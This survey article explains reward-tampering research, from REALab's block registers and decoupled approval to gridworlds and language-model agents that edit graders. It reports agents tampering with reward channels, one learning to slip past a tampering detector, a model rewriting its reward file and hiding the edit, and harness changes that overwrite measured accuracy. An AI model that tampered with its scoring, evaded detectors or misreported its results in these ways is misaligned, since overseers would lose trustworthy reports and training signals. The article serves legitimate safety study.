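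The framework assumes a boundary between agent and environment, but an agent might abandon that assumption. If the agent came to regard the whole universe as part of itself, a goal about its own decision rule could become a goal about the world, which could fail in different ways.

We also usually cannot tell from an agent's behaviour which type of goal it has. A robot that wants a clean floor and a robot that wants to see a clean floor will both sweep if neither knows that it can cover its camera. Once they learn that they can, their behaviour diverges, because only the second has a reason to cover it.

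## How does REALab put the reward channel inside a simulated world, and what did agents do there?

Agents with different goals may behave alike until they can tamper with their reward, so an experimenter who wants to know what kind of agent a training method produces has to give them the chance. Most simulators keep the reward out of the agent's reach. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind described REALab, a platform that puts it within reach.

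### Feedback stored in blocks

REALab's worlds are 3D scenes built with the game engine Unity. The agent controls an avatar, sees the scene from the avatar's viewpoint and collects apples within a time limit. Feedback reaches the agent only through objects that stand in the same rooms as the apples and that the avatar can push, carry or throw. Usually, a simulator sends the reward directly to the agent as a number.

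REALab's main component is the register, which stores values and is named after the part of a computer that holds a single value. Meters take readings from the world, and feedback providers work out what feedback to give. After each action, the feedback provider puts its feedback in a feedback register, and the agent learns from whatever that register then shows. If the agent can ask questions, those also go through a register.

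In Kumar and colleagues' setup, the environment designer builds the world and its registers and defines the true reward. The agent designer chooses only the learning algorithm and its feedback, and even feedback computed from the true reward function has to pass through the blocks. Without this division, the easiest way to prevent tampering would be to glue the blocks to the floor, which would not test the learning algorithm.

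### The two-block register

The simplest register consists of a base block and an offset block. Writing a value moves the offset block to the matching position, measured from where the base is supposed to be. Reading the register measures the actual distance between the two blocks. Suppose the base starts at position 0 and the correct feedback is always 1:

| Event | Base | Offset block | Reading |
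|---|---|---|---|
| The provider writes 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The avatar pushes the offset block by 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The provider writes 1 again | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The avatar pushes the base to −3 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| The provider writes 1 again | −3 | 1 | 4 |

Pushing the offset block corrupts the reading only until the next write puts the block back. No write moves the base, so pushing it corrupts every later reading.

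Over ten steps, the correct readings add up to 10. Pushing the offset block once raises the total to 13, while pushing the base once before the first reading raises it to 40. An agent that plans ahead therefore has much more to gain from pushing the base, but one that cares only about the next reading gains 3 either way.

### Three agents and a locked door

In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a locked door, which opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first, then unlock the door and take the large one.

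Kumar and colleagues describe three agents in this task. The first learns from rewards in the standard way. It carries the blocks around and ignores the apples. The second learns by imitating a demonstrator's actions, and it ignores the blocks. The third learns from value advice, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to in the long run. It does the task but tampers when it gets close to the blocks.

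The third agent behaves this way because its feedback, value advice, already takes the future into account, so the agent only needs to choose the action with the highest score at the current step. It gains nothing extra by crossing the room to reach the blocks, but once a block is within reach, moving it raises the next reading. Uesato and colleagues saw similar behaviour in agents that learned from a supervisor's approval. One gathered apples until it came across a register, threw the register to get a high reading, and then went back to the task.

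An agent with a short planning horizon therefore has no reason to seek out the blocks, but it still has a reason to use them when they are nearby.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues propose a training method, decoupled approval, that is meant to remove the second reason as well. They introduce it through a simpler procedure, in which the agent describes an action it is considering and a supervisor scores it before the agent carries it out. The action cannot corrupt its own score because the score comes first, but the supervisor has to be available at every step. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without making the agent wait for a score before it acts. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The learning algorithm applies the supervisor's answer only to the action the agent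 asked about.

Suppose the agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the feedback that arrives at that step. If the agent always asks for feedback on the action it takes, it observes 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. Now suppose it asks for feedback on an independently drawn action and tampers on 30% of steps. Tampering then adds 3 on average to the feedback about either action, so the agent observes an average of 4 for working and 3 for tampering, and working keeps its 1-point lead.

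For a policy gradient algorithm, the argument takes two lines. If $k$ is the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s, k)$ its true approval and $c_{s'}$ the corruption, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \left[\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\right] \nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s).$$

The corruption depends on the action taken and not on $k$, so its average contribution to the update is a product:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \; \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\right] = 0.$$

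The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so a change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely. Corruption adds noise to individual updates but doesn't push the policy in any direction on average. The supervisor does not need to recognise tampering for this to work.

The method does not teach the agent to avoid tampering. If an action corrupts the feedback but otherwise looks as good as any other, the agent will remain as likely to take it as before.

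#### When corruption depends on the question

The proof assumes that a corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for questions about those same actions. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good.

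Suppose persuasion deserves 0, working deserves 1, and persuading the supervisor adds 10 to the answer about persuasion but doesn't change the answer about working. If the agent persuades with probability $p$, it observes an average of $10p$ for persuasion and 1 for working. Training therefore makes persuasion rarer if $p$ is below 0.1 and more common if $p$ is above it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee of this kind, which requires such actions to be rare, could replace the stronger assumption, but they leave the proof to future work.

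The assumption does not hold exactly in REALab either. Moving the base by 3 adds 3 to any value, which fits the assumption well. But the agent's questions also pass through a register, so moving the wrong block may change which action the supervisor scores.

#### A hidden link between asking and acting

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's score and usually picks the action with the highest one. Its policy changes abruptly during training, so what the agent does and what it asks about become correlated even when the two are drawn independently at each step.

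For example, suppose training with the same two actions alternates between two equally long phases. In the first, the agent tampers on 90% of steps, and 90% of its questions are about tampering. In the second, both figures are 10%. Corruption adds 9 on average in the first phase and 1 in the second. Most questions about tampering fall in the first phase, so their average answer is $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 8.2$. Most questions about working fall in the second, so their average answer is $1 + 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.8$. Tampering therefore looks better, even though working scores 1 point more within each phase.

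The remedy is to give more weight to answers to unlikely questions. Both phases then count equally for both actions. Corruption adds 5 to each action's average, which becomes 6 for working and 5 for tampering.

Uesato and colleagues simulated a world much like this one 100 times for each algorithm, with random starting estimates, and counted the runs in which the agent preferred the right action more than 80% of the time. Decoupled Q-learning met this threshold in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it. Q-learning from ordinary approval never met it. Without the correction, the outcome depended on the starting estimates.

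They also generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions each, in which corruption was larger than the true rewards. The decoupled policy gradient algorithm reached at least 80% of the supervisor's true return in every world. The version that received feedback on the action it took reached that level in 35% of them.

### What happened in Unlock Door

The main experiments used REALab, where agents see images and learn with neural networks. Uesato and colleagues simulated the supervisor rather than using a human. They first trained a reference agent that received true rewards directly instead of through blocks, then used its estimates of each action's long-term value as the approval. An action scored above zero if its estimated value was higher than the average for all available actions. This approval reflected how useful an action was for the task, but took no account of tampering.

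Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, but those that learned from ordinary rewards trained for three times as long. The researchers then ran each trained agent for 5,000 episodes. They judged every agent by its true return and counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10, so the push of 3 in the example above would not count.

| Agent | What it learns from | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
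|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with detector | The same, less a penalty for tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, uncorrected | Approval of a separate action | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | Approval of a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
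| Decoupled policy gradient | Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference | True rewards, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent's return was equivalent to the large apple and about five small ones. The standard agent earned the equivalent of one small apple per episode, but the rewards it observed were roughly 300 times as large as the reference agent's.

Most of the improvement comes from approval and the short horizon rather than decoupling. Replacing ordinary rewards with approval of the action taken cuts tampering by 52 to 60 percentage points, and decoupling cuts it by another 12 to 14. These shares depend on the task. In Unlock Door, a single action moves the avatar only a little, so an agent with a short horizon tampers only if its route to the apples passes a register. Decoupling would matter more for an agent that could complete the tampering with a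 single action, such as the instruction to clear the table where the meter stands.

The differences in tampering are much larger than the variation between training runs, which was under 3 percentage points for the approval agents, though there were only two runs of each. The difference in return between the two policy gradient agents (13.4 and 13.7) is too small to mean much. Decoupled Q-learning still tampered twice as often as the reference agent. Uesato and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the correction works less well when a neural network stores the estimates.

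In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the avatar gathers good objects and avoids bad ones. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents tampered in 3% or fewer, whether or not they used decoupling. The researchers had trained the simulated supervisor to avoid tampering, so its approval already discouraged the agents from tampering. The result shows that good approval can be enough to keep tampering rare, but it provides little evidence about the effect of decoupling.

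The experiments leave out the hardest part of using approval, which is obtaining it. The simulated supervisor had already learned the task from true rewards and could easily answer millions of questions. A human supervisor would have to know the task well enough to judge the long-term consequences of actions the agent never took.

#### Penalising tampering

A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using episodes labelled as having tampering or not, and subtracted its estimate of the probability of tampering from the agent's reward. If the estimate rose above one half, the episode ended. On a standard agent that was not used to train the detector, it detected every episode with tampering.

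An agent trained against the detector still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. The standard agent moved one block to the desired position, while the agent trained against the detector spun around between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time.

The detector had learned to recognize tampering from earlier agents, and an agent could still gain just as much reward by tampering in a different way. Adding the same detector to the reference agent, which had nothing to gain from tampering, cut tampering from 6% to 2% and hardly affected the return. Uesato and colleagues suggest using detectors to decide whether to deploy an agent. But they warn that if a detector also shapes training, tampering may seem to disappear only because the agent has learned to hide it.

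#### Why imitation suffered

The imitation learner ignores the blocks, but its feedback can still become corrupt. When the demonstrations bypassed the blocks, two imitation agents each reached a return of 14.0 and tampered in 8% of episodes. When the demonstrations passed through the blocks, one agent lost about half of its return and the other lost about three quarters.

Uesato and colleagues attribute this largely to how the register encodes the demonstrator's actions, which it stores as whole numbers. If the avatar bumps into the base early in an episode and moves it by 3, a demonstration of action 2 reads as action 5 from then on. The agent then copies the wrong action, although it has no reason to tamper. For an agent that learns from approval, the same bump adds 3 to every score, so the order of the scores doesn't change.

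### REALab as a unit test

Kumar and colleagues regard REALab as a valid but incomplete unit test for tampering incentives. A unit test runs a small part of a program on a case where the correct result is known.

A failure in REALab is informative because the task is easy. The reference agent earned 14.8 in the same world, so the difficulty of finding apples or opening doors cannot explain why the standard agent earned 1.0. Unlike the reference agent's rewards, the standard agent's rewards passed through objects it could move. Rewards in a deployed system also pass through things the agent may be able to influence, so a designer whose method fails in REALab has no obvious reason to expect it to succeed in deployment.

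A success is much weaker evidence, because an agent may pass only because it never found out what the blocks do. Results also depend on the blocks' distance, which Kumar and colleagues tuned for their experiments. An approval agent that tampers only with nearby registers could pass in one layout and fail in another with the same learning algorithm. Passing is also no evidence about corruption that a pair of blocks does not produce, such as a supervisor who gradually changes their mind.

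An agent can corrupt the register by accident. The reference agent did so in 6% of episodes, although it learned nothing from the blocks and could gain nothing by moving them. It presumably bumped into them on its way to the apples. Its rate is an estimate of how often accidents happen, and the standard agent's rate was far higher, at 78%. The difference shows that learning from the blocks changed the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent represents the blocks as the source of its reward or has merely formed a habit of moving them.

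Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that REALab is only partially embedded. The blocks are in the simulated world, but the agent's program, its learning algorithm, and the code that computes the feedback and writes it to the register all run outside it. The avatar therefore cannot damage its own processor or reach the simulated supervisor. If the digital assistant's user had a change of mind, REALab could represent it only as the movement of a block.

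When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced the work on a forum, one reader liked moving feedback into the world but was uneasy about relying on a handwritten model of reliable feedback. The same concern applies to the register, because people chose to store a reward as the distance between two blocks, even though physics determines how far a block moves.

### Later use

REALab runs on an internal simulator, and Kumar and colleagues called it "our internal platform" in their announcement. Other researchers testing for tampering have built their own environments. Opryshko and colleagues, for example, modified standard robot simulations so that the agent could tamper with its reward. In one, a robot arm is meant to reach for a target but gets a bonus of 50 if its tip stays within a small region for 15 consecutive steps, as though it were holding down a button. In another, a four-legged robot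 earns a reward for moving forward. If it moves fast enough and hits the ground with a total force above 400, a simulated sensor fault adds ten times the force to its reward, or more than 4,000.

These tests are easier to repeat than REALab's because they build on widely available simulators. But the researchers wrote each corruption as a formula that adds to the reward, with no button in the region and no object that carries the reward to the robot. The tests check whether an agent exploits a corruption the researchers wrote down, whereas agents in REALab could find unplanned ways of moving the blocks, such as shifting both a little at a time, as one agent learned to do.

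Decoupled approval has had more influence than the REALab platform. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) treats it as an especially pure form of process-based feedback, which scores each of an agent's steps instead of the final result. If a user rates an assistant's individual actions, an action may change the user's later preferences, but those preferences do not affect that action's rating, so training does not reward the assistant for changing them.

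*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) restates decoupled approval in causal terms. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if the agent should have no incentive to influence it, and it includes the reward mechanism among these parts. In decoupled approval, one action sampled from the agent's policy affects the state of the reward mechanism, and the learning algorithm improves a separately sampled action. The action being evaluated therefore has no causal path through the mechanism to its own score.

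In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) keep the short horizon and the far-sighted approval but not the separate draw. Their agents optimise one step at a time, and an overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the future. They describe decoupled approval as similar to their method, but with stronger assumptions and a more conceptual implementation. They prove that their agents have no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agents still have an incentive to manipulate the approval for the current step, which is the incentive decoupling is meant to remove.

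One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments shows that separating the agent from the source of its score is not enough if the score depends on what happens next. A language model first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow does so only 70% of the time. When an overseer scored the rewriting separately from the decision, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality. In a variant that they consider conceptually related to decoupled approval, a separate, frozen model made the decision, and its success became the score for the rewriting. The first model then learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

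## What have simpler test environments shown?

Researchers built simpler worlds for studying tampering before REALab and still do, because small grids run quickly and leave fewer possible explanations for what an agent does. In most of these worlds, an agent can tamper through a special tile or action.

### A reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes eight problems on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In each, the agent learns from a reward function $R$, and the researchers score the agent with a performance function $R^*$ that it never sees. Leike and colleagues call a task a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same and the difficulty lies somewhere other than in the reward.

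In the tomato-watering environment, the agent waters plants by walking onto their tiles, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent is rewarded for the number of tomatoes that look watered, but its performance is measured by the number that are actually watered. On one tile, the agent puts a bucket over its head and sees every tomato as watered, so it gets the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

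Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to use the bucket, earning high rewards but performing poorly. The researchers classify this as "reward gaming", along with a boat race in which the agents step back and forth on one tile. But only the boat race leaves the reward mechanism intact, since the bucket falsifies the mechanism's input, as covering a camera does.

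The whisky-and-gold environment puts a small part of the agent in the world. The agent earns 50 for reaching the gold, which ends the episode, and loses 1 for each step. Drinking a flask of whisky on the way earns 5 but raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of actions it picks at random, to 90%. This is a robustness problem because the reward is correct and drinking is a mistake even by the agent's own standard.

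Rainbow drinks the whisky because it uses Q-learning, which values each state as if the agent will take the best action from then on. Suppose the gold is six steps away, but an agent that has drunk the whisky needs 40 steps on average to reach it. Q-learning values drinking at $5 + 50 - 6 = 49$ and abstaining at 44, although drinking earns only $5 + 50 - 40 = 15$. Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, can correct this overestimate, and a version of Rainbow that used Sarsa avoided the whisky. AIXI makes a similar mistake to Q-learning when it assumes that it will always choose its future actions in the same way.

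The result depends on how many steps of rewards Rainbow adds up as it learns. Leike and colleagues had it learn from one reward at a time, because a version that added up three steps quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

### Can an agent learn the hidden score?

Kumar and colleagues object that it is unclear how an agent trained to maximise one function should learn to maximise another. In REALab, the agent's designer knows the true reward and chooses the feedback, so a failure is evidence against that choice. In the gridworlds, by contrast, the environment supplies the reward.

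Leike and colleagues anticipate the complaint, asking how the agent could know that the bucket is not an ingenious sprinkler that waters every plant. They answer that misspecified rewards are likely in practice, and that an agent could learn the designer's intention from another source, such as human advice, as long as nobody comments on its behaviour in the test environment itself.

This is a fair defence of the environments, but it limits what the original results show. A2C and Rainbow had no other source of information, and Leike and colleagues say that the agents' failure on the specification problems was to be expected. The tomato experiment therefore shows that standard agents find and use the bucket, but not whether a better-designed agent would avoid it.

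Later work supplies some of the missing information. Opryshko and colleagues first train their agents in a safe version of each gridworld. In one gridworld, the agent learns to move a box upwards in the safe version, and the full version adds a cell at the bottom that gives a false reward of 5 when pressed. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language-model agents use one-bit warnings to work out what is dangerous in five of the original gridworlds, including the one with the whisky.

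In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran the gridworlds as text, with prompts that described the grid and the available actions but not the goal. In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao consider this consistent with the model exploiting the bucket. But they estimate the maximum observed reward at about 55, so the model probably spent only a small part of each episode at the bucket.

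A good hidden score can be just as hard to interpret. In an environment that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect.

### Robots whose programs are in the world

Botworld, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein released in 2014, makes far more of the agent part of the world. Its grid contains items and robots, and each robot carries a register machine, a simple computer that keeps its program and data in memory slots called registers. At each step, the simulator reads a command from every robot's output register, carries out the commands, writes what happened into the input registers, and runs each robot's program for a limited time. Robots can inspect one another's programs, take one another apart, and build new robots from the parts.

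In Botworld, the agent's program is subject to the same rules as the rest of the world, so no sharp boundary separates it from its environment. Kumar and colleagues write that in Botworld "everything is a register", which is a slight exaggeration because the items and robot parts are basic objects. In REALab, by contrast, the agent's program runs outside the simulated world.

One Botworld game shows the difference. A second robot holds a valuable item and will carry it to the player's home square only if a visiting robot is running the shortest possible program that never acts. To win, the player's robot must walk over and replace its own program with that one. The second robot inspects the program itself, so standing still is not enough.

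Botworld has no reward signal. A player's score is the value of the items that robots in the player's home square are carrying when the game ends, and no robot can change what those items are worth. Botworld is therefore better suited to studying how agents protect, rewrite or reveal their programs than to studying reward tampering.

Botworld is also poorly suited to deep learning. *Exploring Botworld* says that people write the robots' programs by hand, using four basic instructions that clear, join, split or copy the contents of registers. Even the small neural networks in the 2017 gridworld experiments had more than 10,000 connections, and a version embedded in Botworld would have to run and train such a network within the robot's time limit. REALab's agents are ordinary Python programs, so they can use standard deep learning software.

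### A button that satisfies every need

Two studies from November 2026 add a tampering action to DoorKey, a gridworld in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives the agent three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5, grows over time and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agent earns a reward for reducing its total drive $D$:

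$$D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}).$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, because the intermediate terms cancel. The total can therefore never exceed the starting drive, $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$.

DoorKey has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. Metoyer turned this action into a button that sets all three needs to zero. This is tampering, because it changes the numbers that the reward function reads. But unlike jamming the meter, it gives the agent no reason to abandon the task. An episode that fails earns at most 0.75, while the best successful route, which includes one or two button presses, earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts.

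Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training. Across four settings, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the button, compared with 2 of 80 when the same random seeds were run with the button. With the button, agents picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. In a second task, KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none did with it.

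Further controls in one of the DoorKey settings separate the effect of the need signal from that of the button:

| Training condition | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Goal reward and needs, no button | 20 of 20 |
| Goal reward and needs, free button | 1 of 20 |
| Same, each press costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Same, each press costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |

The need signal helped until the agent could satisfy it directly, and then it was worse than no signal. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to restore learning. An agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a full episode, so it would lose 9.1 at that penalty and only 0.91 at the lower penalty of 0.01. The penalty worked in DoorKey because the experimenter knew exactly which action was tampering. REALab has no single action to penalize. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent can tamper there in many ways, including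 by pushing a block without touching it directly.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a reward chosen for its usefulness would be more robust. A search over 240 candidate rewards, each built from four needs, selected one that helped PPO learn DoorKey and another task. No button was available during the search. Metoyer then trained new DoorKey agents with this reward, 20 with a free button and 20 without. All 20 runs without the button solved the task, compared with 4 of the 20 with it. Average success over all of training was 83% without the button and 14% with it.

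Before running the search, Metoyer had published a rule predicting that average success would fall if the selected reward function rewarded the agent for pressing the button at the start of an episode. It did, so Metoyer predicted a fall before training any agent with the button. The search could not select against this weakness because its training tasks never exposed it. The two studies support each other, but they share an author, a learning algorithm and most of their design.

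### Did the agents seek the button?

An agent that chose randomly among the seven actions would press the button on 14.3% of steps. Agents in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* pressed it on 7.9% of steps at the end of training. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the median rates were 6.1% and 9.6% in the two settings where needs grew slowly, and 27.0% and 18.9% in the two where they grew quickly.

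Press rates below chance do not fit an agent that gives up its task to keep pressing a button. The agents' choices in *Satisfied, Not Solving* also remained close to random overall. Metoyer therefore considers it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task, and that its press rate adjusted to how fast the needs grew, than to say that "PPO learns to tamper." Counting presses per episode would hide the low press rate, because an agent that fails the task has hundreds of steps in which to press by accident.

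A low pressing rate does not show that the agents were indifferent to the button, either. The reward for a press depends only on needs that have built up since the last one. In the slow settings, each need grows by 1/160 per step, so pressing again after ten steps gives a reward of at most $3 \times (10/160)^2 \approx 0.012$. An agent seeking relief would have little reason to press often.

Some evidence suggests that the agents responded to the button. After 200,000 training steps, the median press rate was 25% in one slow setting and 71% in one fast setting, both well above chance. In three of the four settings, the final rate was also far higher than in the runs where the button did nothing, though agents that had learned the task had good reason to stop wasting steps on a useless button.

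The button could harm learning even if agents didn't seek it out. Even occasional presses keep the needs low, so picking up the key or opening the door brings little further relief. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96% of the maximum need reward while failing the task. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards from pressing also drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. This would explain why agents did worse with this signal than without it, but Metoyer did not test it. The studies are therefore strong evidence that an accessible button can ruin learning, but much weaker evidence that the agents pursued it.

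### What each environment places in the world

The table compares these environments with REALab and two grids described earlier. A part counts as in the world if the agent's actions can change it. The entries for the AIXIjs grids combine four versions, each exposing one part.

| Environment | Reward signal | Reward function | Sensors or other inputs to the reward | Agent's program | How interference arises |
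|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXIjs grids | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Scripted tile |
| Rocks and diamonds | No | Yes | No | No | Scripted tiles |
| Tomato watering | No | No | Yes | No | Scripted tile |
| Whisky and gold | No | No | No | Exploration rate only | Scripted tile |
| DoorKey with a button | No | No | Yes, the need levels | No | Scripted action |
| REALab | Yes, as blocks | No | Yes, the meter readings | No | General physics |
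| Botworld | None exists | No, the game fixes the scoring | Input registers, but they do not set the score | Yes | General rules of the world |

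## What has happened with language-model agents that can reach their own graders?

A language-model agent works on an ordinary computer rather than in a grid or a simulated room. The model writes a command, a program called a shell runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. The agent can therefore open, edit, delete and run files. If one of those files helps produce its score, the agent can tamper with the score without any special tile or button.

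Suppose the agent has to fix a function that calculates dates. The grader runs 20 tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the function is right for every date. The observed reward is the result that reaches the evaluator or the training algorithm. An agent that stores the 20 expected answers in the function has gamed the reward, because the tests ran as intended but covered too little. An agent that rewrites the test file so every test passes has tampered. In a corrupt feedback MDP, the corruption function would leave the result unchanged while the test file is intact and change it to 1 once the agent has rewritten the file.

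What the agent can reach depends on where each part runs:

| Part | Usual location | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Files for the task | The agent's sandbox, an isolated virtual computer | Yes, as part of its job |
| Tests and scoring script | The same sandbox or a separate machine | Easily in the first case, only by breaking in otherwise |
| A model that grades the work | A separate machine | Not the model, but the text it reads |
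| Services that several sandboxes share | The same network | Not by design |
| Learning algorithm and model weights | Separate machines | Not by design |

Scoring a submission again with a clean copy of the grader roughly separates tampering from gaming. Rewriting the tests no longer helps the submission, but using stored answers still does. Rescoring misses submissions that attack the grader when it opens them, such as the theorem-proving submission that disabled part of an isolated check.

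### A mock reward file

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned mild ways to cheat would go on to tamper with its reward. They built a series of training environments, each offering a worse way to cheat than the last. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished.

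The last environment was used only for testing, not training. A user asked how many rounds of training the model had completed. The model had a folder with one file that appeared to compute its reward and another that checked whether anyone had changed the first. It knew it was in training, and it had a scratchpad it believed nobody would read.

The model altered the reward file in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In seven of these it also hid the change from the check. A model without the earlier training never altered the file in 100,000 trials. Training the sycophancy away afterwards made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it.

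#### What the transcripts contained

Critics who read the published transcripts thought most looked harmless. The reward file only returned −10, whatever the input. The model often noted, correctly, that no working training system would use such a function, and tried to repair it. It frequently told the user what it had done. One critic rated the first 25 of 48 altered-reward samples (by a slightly different count) and found an apparently bad motive in 14. Only 6 had both a fairly clearly bad motive and an edit hidden from the user. The critic therefore suggested dividing the paper's rates by two or four.

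Another complaint was that the file could not have been the function training the model. The test was therefore like a room with a hole in the floor and a sign telling visitors not to step in it, and a confused visitor might assume that the experimenters wanted someone to try.

The researchers replied that the user had asked only for a count, so rewriting the reward file was objectionable whatever reason the model gave. They suspected that earlier training had taught the model to invent respectable reasons, because part of its reward came from a second model that judged how helpful, honest and harmless its answers were. They had chosen a constant −10 because it was easy for the models of the time to reason about. But they agreed that the paper should have described the harmless-looking cases, and they added a passage saying several of the seven concealed edits came from honest attempts at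 the task and from confusion.

The critics' correction lowers the rate but doesn't change the result of the comparison. A quarter of the 45 cases is about 11 in 32,768, or about 34 in 100,000, and the model without the special training had none, so the earlier environments did change the model's behaviour. However, the experiment provides little evidence about the secure feedback assumption, because the file had no connection to any real training. The experiment tested what a model would do with apparent access to its reward, in a setting built to encourage cheating.

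Even a low rate could matter if the file were real. At 1 in 730, a model would tamper about 14 times in a training run with 10,000 such episodes, and each time it could earn a high reward that made further tampering more likely. The critic who raised this point also thought it very unlikely that developers would be careless enough to let a model reach its reward mechanism.

### Altered graders and weak tests

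Later reports of reward hacking often count tampering together with other kinds of cheating. Thaman's benchmark does this, so its exploit rates do not measure how often agents changed a grader.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. An agent that had to recreate a software package broke through its testing interface, copied the original program into its submission and received a high reward. By the definitions used here, this was gaming, because the scorer worked correctly on a submission that did behave like the original. The break-in did not corrupt the reward channel, though it could still be a serious security matter.

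*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) cites chess experiments in which some agents modified the evaluation environment when they seemed unlikely to win by ordinary play. If an agent changes the stored position of the pieces, it tampers with the scorer's input, like the bucket in the tomato-watering grid, and the scorer correctly evaluates a false board. The paper also cites work in which learning to exploit rewards in coding tasks coincided with wider misbehaviour, including attempted sabotage 12% of the time in one safety-research test. As in the Anthropic case, the later misbehaviour went beyond the reward.

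### Agents that rewrite their own scoring code

A language-model agent runs inside a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, memory and instructions. A self-improving agent repeatedly changes its harness, tests each new variant and keeps the ones that do well. In some systems, the agent is also allowed to edit the code that runs and scores those tests.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies changes that make a variant look better without making it more capable, or that break other rules a trustworthy test depends on. In one example, a large and mostly useful change contains two lines that overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

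They classify each case by the part of the process it affects:

- *Execution* runs a variant.
- *Evaluation* turns its output into a score.
- *Selection* decides which variants to keep.
- *Recording* stores versions and results.
- *Propagation* passes code, memory or records to later rounds.

They also classify it by which of seven obligations it violates. These require that measurements support the conclusions drawn from them, records match what they record, edits follow the required procedure, actions stay within permitted limits, protected files remain intact, results carry the right source, and nothing required is missing. The overwritten accuracy violates the obligation on records, because the stored value doesn't match the result. The classification doesn't depend on the model's intentions or on whether the change raised its score, so it covers more than reward tampering.

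#### How often an auditor finds tampering

To test whether language models could detect such changes, Wang and colleagues used a model to insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. The two edits in each pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke a rule. The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, correctly classified 90.4% of the edits when told where to look. When auditors had to find the edits themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol located 86.7% of the bad ones but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones.

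Wang and colleagues then used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit published runs of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents modify their workspaces but not their harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings still present in the final best agent | A large share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown | Execution, 42% |
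| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 | Evaluation, 59% |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 | Recording, 30% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 | Execution, 41% |
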